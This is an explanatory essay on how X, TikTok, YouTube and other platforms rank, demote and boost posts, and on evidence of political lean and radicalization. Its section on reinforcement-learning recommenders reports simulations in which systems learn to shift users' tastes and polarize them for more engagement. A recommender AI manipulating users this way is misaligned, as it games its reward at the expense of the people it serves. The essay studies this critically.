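In September 2023, X previewed a feature that would alert people when it had "added a label to your account which may impact its reach" (Fortune, 2023). Alongside the August 2026 code, X began testing a tool called Under the Hood. Social Media Today reported that X offered it to a random group of eligible accounts, which had to be at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month.

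X's official shadowban checker produces a file of monthly totals. In Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026), a programmer describes downloading the file for July, when the account published 383 posts. X had labelled two of them (0.52%) as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who didn't follow the account. The account itself had no labels.

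An account with no labels of its own and 381 unlabelled posts was not under the kind of general shadow ban people usually fear that month, at least not one that works through labels. But the file does not identify the two labelled posts, and it covers only the previous calendar month, so a file like this wouldn't tell Mina whether today's post had a label.

*Demoted, but not labelled*, by Clayton Bax (writing as Onyx Digital), describes a different gap, in which X can demote a reply without leaving a label for the tool to report. When X ranks replies in a conversation that involves an account with more than 15,000 followers, a language model scores each reply from zero to three. X normally labels a reply that scores zero, but its code skips the label for government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score. The code still saves the zero, so X can demote their replies anyway.

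Bax had not seen the tool's output, and only X knows how often this happens. The exemption also covers officials and prominent accounts, so an ordinary user whose reply scored zero should still get the label. A more important limit for most people is that the ranking score produces no labels. If the model predicts that nobody will reply to a post, or that many viewers will tap "not interested", the post ranks lower and the file stays empty.

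X says on its help page *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* that it does not limit posts because of someone's opinions. X also says there that if someone posts to a number of accounts and those accounts block or mute them, it treats this as a strong signal that people don't want to see the posts. A person with an unpopular opinion could therefore lose reach because of that opinion without X breaking this policy.

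Users of Instagram's Account Status have had longer to judge such tools. *Sexy jail and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing, which Instagram often keeps out of its recommendations. The paper criticises this kind of transparency, which can protect a company from accusations of secrecy without properly explaining its decisions.

Europeans have a stronger remedy. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post's visibility, and its preamble includes demotion and shadow banning. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled under the act that X should have properly explained why it restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material. Bax notes that a South African user has no equivalent right, although the code is the same.

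### When staff promote posts by hand

The best-known boost is the one Twitter's engineers reportedly gave Musk. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton described it in February 2023 in the Platformer newsletter article *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first*. During the Super Bowl on 12 February, Musk's tweet about one of the teams got just over 9 million views, while President Biden's tweet about the same team got about 29 million. Musk flew to San Francisco that night, and about 80 people were soon working on the problem. By the following afternoon, Schiffer and Newton reported, engineers had made Musk's tweets bypass the usual filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000.

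Many users opened the app to find their feeds full of Musk's tweets. Musk joked about adjusting the "algorithm", and engineers later reduced the multiplier. He then denied Schiffer and Newton's story, saying that his likes and views per follower showed no unusual boost. Their story relied on unnamed employees and internal messages, but it fits what users saw at the time better than Musk's denial does.

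Musk had also complained that month that the ranking was accidentally suppressing him. He said it counted how many people had blocked an account, when it should have used the share of followers who had done so. An account with 100 million followers would have 100,000 blocks if only 0.1% of them blocked it, far more than a small account that most of its readers disliked. If he was right, the effect on the platform's owner was much like a shadow ban.

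When Twitter released its code at the end of March, readers found a field called "author_is_elon" alongside fields for Democrats and Republicans. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* includes one reader's reaction that these authors were "special cased". Twitter's engineers said the fields only collected statistics, and the company soon deleted them, noting that they measured "how often Tweets from specific user groups are served".

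Researchers interpret the fields differently. Wiedemann, quoted by Leibniz-HBI, says they reveal a preference for Musk's posts. Messing found that they fed metrics to Twitter's experiment platform, which supports the company's explanation, since counting Musk's tweets doesn't raise their scores. But Messing adds that anyone who had built a boost for Musk would want this kind of measurement to see how it was working. The Musk field is therefore consistent with the February story but is poor evidence for it on its own.

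TikTok's staff routinely promoted videos, a practice they called "heating". In January 2023, Emily Baker-White reported in the Forbes article *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* that employees could push a chosen video into people's feeds until it reached a set number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos received around 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok said it promoted some videos to introduce celebrities and new creators, and that these were about 0.002% of the videos in its feeds.

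Both figures could be true, because one is a share of views and the other seems to be a share of videos. If they described the same feed, a heated video would have received at least 500 times as many views as the average one. TikTok used heating mainly to attract influencers and brands, but some employees also heated their own videos or those of people they knew. So a creator who suspected that a rival's sudden success was unnatural could occasionally have been right.

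Some favouritism is a matter of policy. In 2023, Twitter gave higher scores to paying subscribers' tweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the code noted that Twitter's subscription page advertised priority for subscribers' replies but did not mention this boost. The 2026 code also contains a filter for Brazil's elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law. X intended this filter to limit political posts, and its engineers quoted the relevant statute in a comment beside the rule.

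### Twitter's lean in seven countries

Before Musk bought Twitter, many American conservatives believed that it suppressed them. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) reports a test by Twitter's own researchers of how the ranking treated politicians from different parties. The researchers compared nearly two million users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 with a group on the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets by elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020.

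The researchers expressed the difference as amplification. If a party's tweets reached the same share of people in both groups, its amplification was 0%, and if they reached twice the share in the ranked group, it was 100%. In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Germany was the exception. These were the two largest gaps:

| Country | Main party of the left or centre-left | Main party of the right |
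|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% |

All four parties reached more people through the ranked feed than through a chronological one, so the ranking suppressed none of them. But it amplified Canada's Conservatives much more than its Liberals. In the United States, it also amplified right-leaning news sources more than left-leaning ones. The ranking did not amplify the far left and far right more than moderate parties.

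Two members of the same party could get very different amplification, so the averages are a poor guide to how any one politician fared. A Conservative who thought their tweets were getting little amplification may have been right. The Twitter Files are also consistent with this result, because visibility filters can limit a few accounts on the right while the ranking score favours the right as a whole.

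Twitter published the findings and said it did not know the cause. This makes it very unlikely that the company deliberately favoured the right, since its critics accused it of the opposite and it had little to gain from the result. Politicians on the right may have written tweets that drew more replies, or had more active followers.

### X around the 2024 election

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, within hours of the attempt on Trump's life. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for a sudden change in engagement with Musk's posts and found one at about that date. Views per post rose by 138%, likes by 186% and reposts by 238%, and the increases were larger than for other prominent accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not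 likes or reposts.

This could have happened without X changing its algorithm to help Musk, although many people took it as proof of such a change. A billionaire endorsing a candidate on the day the candidate was shot was major news, and people would have looked for Musk's posts anyway. The figures fit this explanation somewhat better. A crude boost like the one in February 2023 pushes posts at people who aren't interested, so reposts should grow more slowly than views. Reposts of Musk's posts grew faster than views, with the same number of views bringing about 42% more reposts than before. A boost aimed only at Musk's admirers could still produce this pattern. The Republican accounts' figures fit a boost better than Musk's do, since their views grew without a matching rise in likes or reposts.

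Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) created 120 accounts so that real users' interests would not affect the results, and recorded the accounts' For You feeds for six weeks before the election. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, they report that accounts following left-wing or right-wing users got extra posts from their own side and fewer from the other. New accounts with no political history got feeds that leaned right.

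The new accounts' lean can't have come from their own behaviour, but it could have come from other users' behaviour. When the system has no data about a viewer, it has to rely on what is popular, and by 2024 many left-wing users had left X. The accounts also only recorded what X showed them, so the study can't show how long such a lean lasts once a real person starts liking and muting posts.

### Switching real users between feeds

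*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 active American users in summer 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the For You feed or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Some were already using their assigned feed, and others had to switch.

The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one, by 2.9 percentage points, and considerably fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one also became more conservative on several questions than people who stayed on the chronological feed:

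| Opinion after seven weeks | Effect of switching the ranking on |
|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 points |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points |
| Viewing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably | −7.4 points |

People's party support and their hostility to the other side did not change detectably. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues explain that this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they returned to chronological order. The gap of 2.9 points may therefore understate the ranking's effect.

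Random assignment makes this experiment the best evidence that X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023. It ran a few months after the reported boost for Musk, and X has since replaced the ranking model, so the lean could be much larger or smaller today.

### Why a lean does not show intent

A formula with no term for politics can favour one party. Suppose the average viewer has a 1% chance of liking a post by party A and a 0.4% chance of replying to it. For party B, the chances are 2% and 0.2%. With X's August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, party A's post scores 0.025 and party B's 0.020. If X cut the weight on replies to 2, party B's post would score higher, at 0.014 to party A's 0.013. An engineer who made this change to reduce arguments could reverse the feed's political lean without knowing it.

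Platforms sometimes cite the lack of such a term as a defence. *Critical Algorithmic Literacy* (Cotter, 2020) describes a lawsuit in which four Black creators accused YouTube of discriminating against them through its algorithms. YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, replied, "It's not like our systems understand race". A judge later dismissed the case, but a system can treat racial groups differently without having any information about race. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that models trained to spot offensive tweets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English. The models had no information about race and had learned the pattern from people's ratings.

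Neutral code doesn't rule out deliberate suppression or favouritism, because a published weight doesn't show why anyone chose it. Evidence of intent would come from the test results that managers saw and the reasons they gave for a decision.

There is evidence of this kind for one decision at Facebook. In October 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had planned a change in late 2017 to show less political news, and that policy executives worried about its effect on right-wing sites such as the Daily Wire. Engineers reworked the change to affect left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones more than first planned, and Zuckerberg approved it. Facebook denied intending to harm any particular publisher. By the Journal's account, though, people at Facebook considered the effect on each side and then adjusted the ranking, which no measurement of the finished feed could have revealed.

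The party metrics that Messing found could show whether X's managers knew that a change favoured one side when they launched it, but X has not published them. In January 2025 the European Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered it to preserve documents about future changes until the end of that year. According to Onyx Digital, the Commission widened its investigation in January 2026 to examine how X manages the risks of its recommendations.

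## Does the algorithm try to change its users?

Any feed can change what people like. Someone who keeps seeing football videos may become a fan, however the feed chose them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the best strategy for a system rewarded for clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then show them things they are likely to click on. According to Russell, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make users more extreme. He names the resurgence of fascism as one consequence.

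The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated system would try to change its users but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing what someone wants is difficult, and that a system can gain far more by showing people things they already like. The post also distinguishes changing people's tastes from giving them information. Someone who discovers a new channel will probably click on its next videos too, but may have wanted something like it all along.

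Russell is right only if recommendations change people's tastes and some tastes produce more clicks than others. The system must also count later clicks and connect them to earlier recommendations. Most of the ranking formulas that outsiders have seen do not do this.

### Two days of recommendations

X's published formula includes a prediction of whether the viewer will follow the author, and a follow would affect later feeds, but the formula has no term for what the viewer will click on next week. Facebook's 2018 formula counted some later activity through downstream MSI, but only other people's comments and shares.

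Reinforcement learning, which trains software to maximize the total reward from a sequence of actions, can add the missing term. In a feed, each recommendation is an action, and the reward might be clicks, viewing time or return visits over the following hours or weeks.

Suppose Leo has a 10% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 6% chance of clicking on a video by a political commentator. Gardening videos don't change his tastes, but if the commentator appears in his feed on Monday, his chance of clicking on the commentator's next video rises to 20% on Tuesday. One video is unlikely to have such a large effect, but this keeps the example to two days.

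| Monday | Tuesday | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Gardening | Commentator | 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 |
| Commentator | Gardening | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 |
| Commentator | Commentator | 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26 |

A ranker that predicts only the next click recommends gardening on Monday because it is more likely to be clicked (10% versus 6%), and does the same on Tuesday. A system trained on the total for both days recommends the commentator twice, which loses 0.04 expected clicks on Monday but gains 0.10 on Tuesday. Such systems usually count later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. If a click on Tuesday counted for less than 40% of a click on Monday, the long-run system would recommend gardening too.

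This training only requires records of many similar people in which those who saw the commentator on Monday clicked more in total. The system doesn't have to represent Leo's mind or the idea of persuasion. The same calculation would favour a first piano lesson that made people want a second, and most of them would consider that a good recommendation.

Scoring each post separately removes the reward for changing people, but the recommendations can still change them. If Leo's chance of clicking on the commentator had been 11% at the start, the next-click ranker would have recommended the commentator for that reason alone, and Leo's tastes would have shifted just as much.

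### What happens with simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a test for this behaviour. A system exploits user tampering if it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect people's preferences. The long-run system in Leo's example meets this definition on Monday, and the next-click ranker does not.

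In one experiment, researchers trained a recommendation system on five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user got 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other post. Some research suggests that seeing opposing views can make people more partisan, so each post from the other side made the simulated partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

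The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying a partisan user's side. In the second quarter it mostly recommended posts from the opposite side, although few of them got clicks. It then recommended posts from the user's own side for the second half. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whose preferences it could not shift.

This yields more clicks overall. Showing the strongly left-wing user seven right-wing posts loses about two expected clicks. If those posts raise the chance of a click on left-wing posts from 40% to the 75% maximum, the last 15 recommendations gain about five.

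A much simpler system got similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten posts and then staying with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy even though a safer one was available. The result also suggests that a company could rule out the polarizing strategy with little loss of reward.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared systems that optimize for a user's next action with systems that optimize for long-run engagement. Simulated users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers scored the users' choices in two ways, by their tastes at the time and by the tastes they had started with.

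| System | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the next-action system, but what people chose had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. The next-action system also changed people's tastes, though less. The penalty in the last row compared people's tastes with their original ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. It greatly reduced the shift but also eliminated all of the extra engagement.

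Both teams designed simulations in which the system could change users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which the long-run system would act on its incentive to do so. Their results show that ordinary training can find a way to change users where one exists, but they cannot show how easily real people's tastes change, or whether changing them would earn a company more than better recommendations would.

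### Which feeds count later rewards?

YouTube has published the most detail about its use of reinforcement learning. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that picked candidates from millions of videos. Its "long term" reward covered only 4 to 10 hours. One improvement raised the time people spent watching by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the system the cleanest public example of the method inside a working recommender, but notes that it was only part of that recommender. Many other sources also supplied candidates, and a separate model ranked them.

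Minmin Chen, one of the system's designers, later told a conference that "We can really lead the users towards a different state". The New Statesman found this dystopian. The phrase is less sinister than it sounds, because in reinforcement learning a user's state is the system's summary of their situation and history. But Chen was describing an alternative to recommending familiar content, and the aim was to widen people's tastes so that they would spend more time on YouTube.

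The training method made it hard for this system to learn long plans. The system learned from records of what people had watched after recommendations by older systems. The method corrected for the difference between the old and new systems at each recommendation, but not for the difference in what they would recommend next. If a video increased the total reward only when the new system followed it with something the old ones rarely showed, that video would have received little credit until later rounds of training.

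When *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, YouTube's main ranking model still scored videos by immediate engagement, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). The paper reports a three-week test that replaced this score with an estimate of long-run engagement for a small share of users, who then spent longer in each session. Russell's account therefore did not fit YouTube's main ranker at the time, though it came closer to describing Chen and colleagues' system.

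The idea that the algorithm tries to change its users fits better now than it used to. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking system, designed for long-term results, that YouTube has launched on its home page, beside videos and in Shorts. The system learns from people's activity over the past few days, and its main reward is their satisfaction with what they watched. It scores a video by combining the chance that someone will click on it before leaving the page with an estimate of how much more satisfaction will follow if they click than if they leave. In tests, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a later improvement added 0.66%.

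This system could learn that videos on a certain topic lead to more viewing over the next few days, perhaps because those videos change what people want. But it has only about 10,000 parameters, and most of its inputs are predictions from other models or general facts such as a video's topic, so it would have difficulty planning a sequence of videos to shift one person's politics.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has gone further and fully launched a system trained to shorten the time between a person's visits, which Cai (2023) describes in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later system that estimates the lifelong value of bringing a particular viewer and author together. In a test on a fifth of users, it raised weekly retention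 by 0.021%. Kuaishou considers even 0.02% highly significant because of the app's size.

Spotify comes closest to making a change in users an explicit goal. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a model that forecasts how strong a listening habit someone will form with an item, such as a podcast, if Spotify recommends it. Several parts of the app already used this approach when Spotify's researchers first published it. Someone who finds a podcast this way and listens every week has changed their behaviour, as the model predicted, and is probably glad of it. According to the paper, ranking by the chance of brief, immediate engagement is still common in the industry.

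Pinterest has been testing similar methods. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month experiment with around 12 million users per group. Pinterest ranked posts partly by whether people would come back to them after saving them, and returning users' clicks on saved posts rose by about 1%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that in 2026 Pinterest tested rewards for later activity on 1.5% of its home feed traffic for three to four weeks.

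Some large feeds now do count later rewards, but the forum writer's objection about noise still applies. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point as Narayanan, that one recommendation is only weakly connected to whether someone comes back. Much larger gains are possible within a session. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that on a video platform, a system trained on rewards for the whole session got 15.81% more views of at least ten seconds than one optimized only for the next step. The two measures are not directly comparable, but engineers seem to find it much easier to influence the rest of someone's visit than whether they will return next week.

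### Could A/B tests favour changing people?

A ranker that only predicts the next click could still change people in profitable ways if engineers choose between versions of it by how often users return. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they looked for changes in training that would make the learner act on it.

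In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and its points depended on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Points for defecting now | Points for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. Cooperating, like showing Leo the commentator on Monday, gives up some reward now for a larger one later. A learner rewarded only for the current round should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

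Krueger and colleagues then trained many of these learners side by side. At intervals, they replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners now often cooperated, although each one still learned only from its current reward. Those that happened to cooperate had better scores when the researchers chose which learners to copy, so they became more common.

The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated news feed, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic. Selection among 20 recommenders made people's interests drift faster and further, but only once the recommenders predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, selection reduced the drift.

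Companies run A/B tests on rankers and keep the version that brings more people back. Suppose two versions both predict only the next click, but one happens to show more accounts that post stories in instalments. Some users get into the habit of checking for the next part and open the app more often, so the company launches that version, even though nobody planned to create the habit and no model predicted it.

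*SWIM* (August 2026) reported a seven-day test on Kuaishou's main feed in which a new method of choosing lists of videos raised time on the app by 0.351% and retention by 0.048%. Better recommendations or stronger habits could produce the same figures, so the test doesn't show which caused the gains.

However, selection is much weaker in a company than in the simulation. Engineers compare only a few versions at a time, and their tests are too short to reward a change in taste that takes months to develop. They also choose which ideas to test, and few of them are random. The effect is more plausible for habits that form within days than for a slow change in someone's politics.

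To find out whether a ranking algorithm changes its users, a company could put both groups in a test back on the same ranking afterward. If they still chose different posts, the test had changed the users. The company could then check many past tests to see whether the versions it launched had changed people more than rejected versions that got as many immediate clicks. It would need surveys to find out whether people welcomed the changes.

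*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several cohorts of users to estimate long-term effects from short tests when the users themselves change. But the method measures engagement and how much value users will bring before they leave, which matter to a company whether or not users like how their tastes have changed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The 2023 experiment on X showed that a ranked feed can leave lasting changes in whom people follow, but it did not show that X's engineers had selected a ranking because of those changes.

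Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy: repeatedly moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. The equivalent for a company would be to swap users between versions of its algorithm every day. The remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news feed.

### Does YouTube radicalize its viewers?

The best-known version of Russell's claim is that YouTube's recommendations lead people from ordinary videos to extremist ones. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose began investigating because online extremists kept naming YouTube when he asked how they had become radicalized. Many said they had gone to YouTube to watch videos about games or sports. A study by Ribeiro and colleagues, quoted in a thesis by Tomkins, found that users "consistently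 migrate from milder to more extreme content".

Accounts like these are good evidence that some people became extremists while using YouTube. They are weaker evidence that the recommendations caused it, because someone whose views are hardening for other reasons will also look for more extreme videos. To tell whether the recommendations had an effect, researchers have to know what the same person would have watched without them.

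*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used automated accounts to study this question. Some bots replayed the viewing of real users. Others started with the same history, then followed fixed rules for choosing from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan content.

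The team also had bots with a partisan viewing history switch to moderate videos. Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) reports that the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting the earlier preference after about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more gradually. A recommender that stops responding to someone's past political viewing so quickly is poorly suited to changing their politics over several months. But bots have no opinions to change, so the experiment shows what YouTube recommended and not how watching those videos affects people.

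*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already had high racial and gender resentment. People who did not subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them and rarely followed the ones they saw.

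This pattern fits a recommender that gives people more of what they have already chosen. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (2025) found a similar pattern using bots that engaged with videos expressing particular emotions. Such reinforcement can be harmful, but the bots had shown these preferences before YouTube reinforced them.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they changed the recommendations so that some people got a balanced selection and others an increasingly one-sided one. Participants chose what to watch, then answered questions about policy. The slanted recommendations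 had little effect on their opinions.

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for an average of 23 minutes. That is long enough to cast doubt on the idea that one evening of recommendations transforms people's politics, but far too short to test the effects of a year of them. When Piccardi and colleagues made feeds on X more or less hostile, they did find a small effect on people's feelings about the other party after ten days.

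YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, and the browsing data date from after that change. The extremists Roose interviewed may have used a recommender that behaved differently, so these studies cannot show that those interviewees were wrong about their own experience.

These studies are also too small to detect rare cases. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers' warning that even low levels of amplification can do damage across so many users. About 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly. If its recommendations radicalized one in 10,000 of them, that would be nearly 25,000 people, but a sample of 1,181 would probably include none of them.
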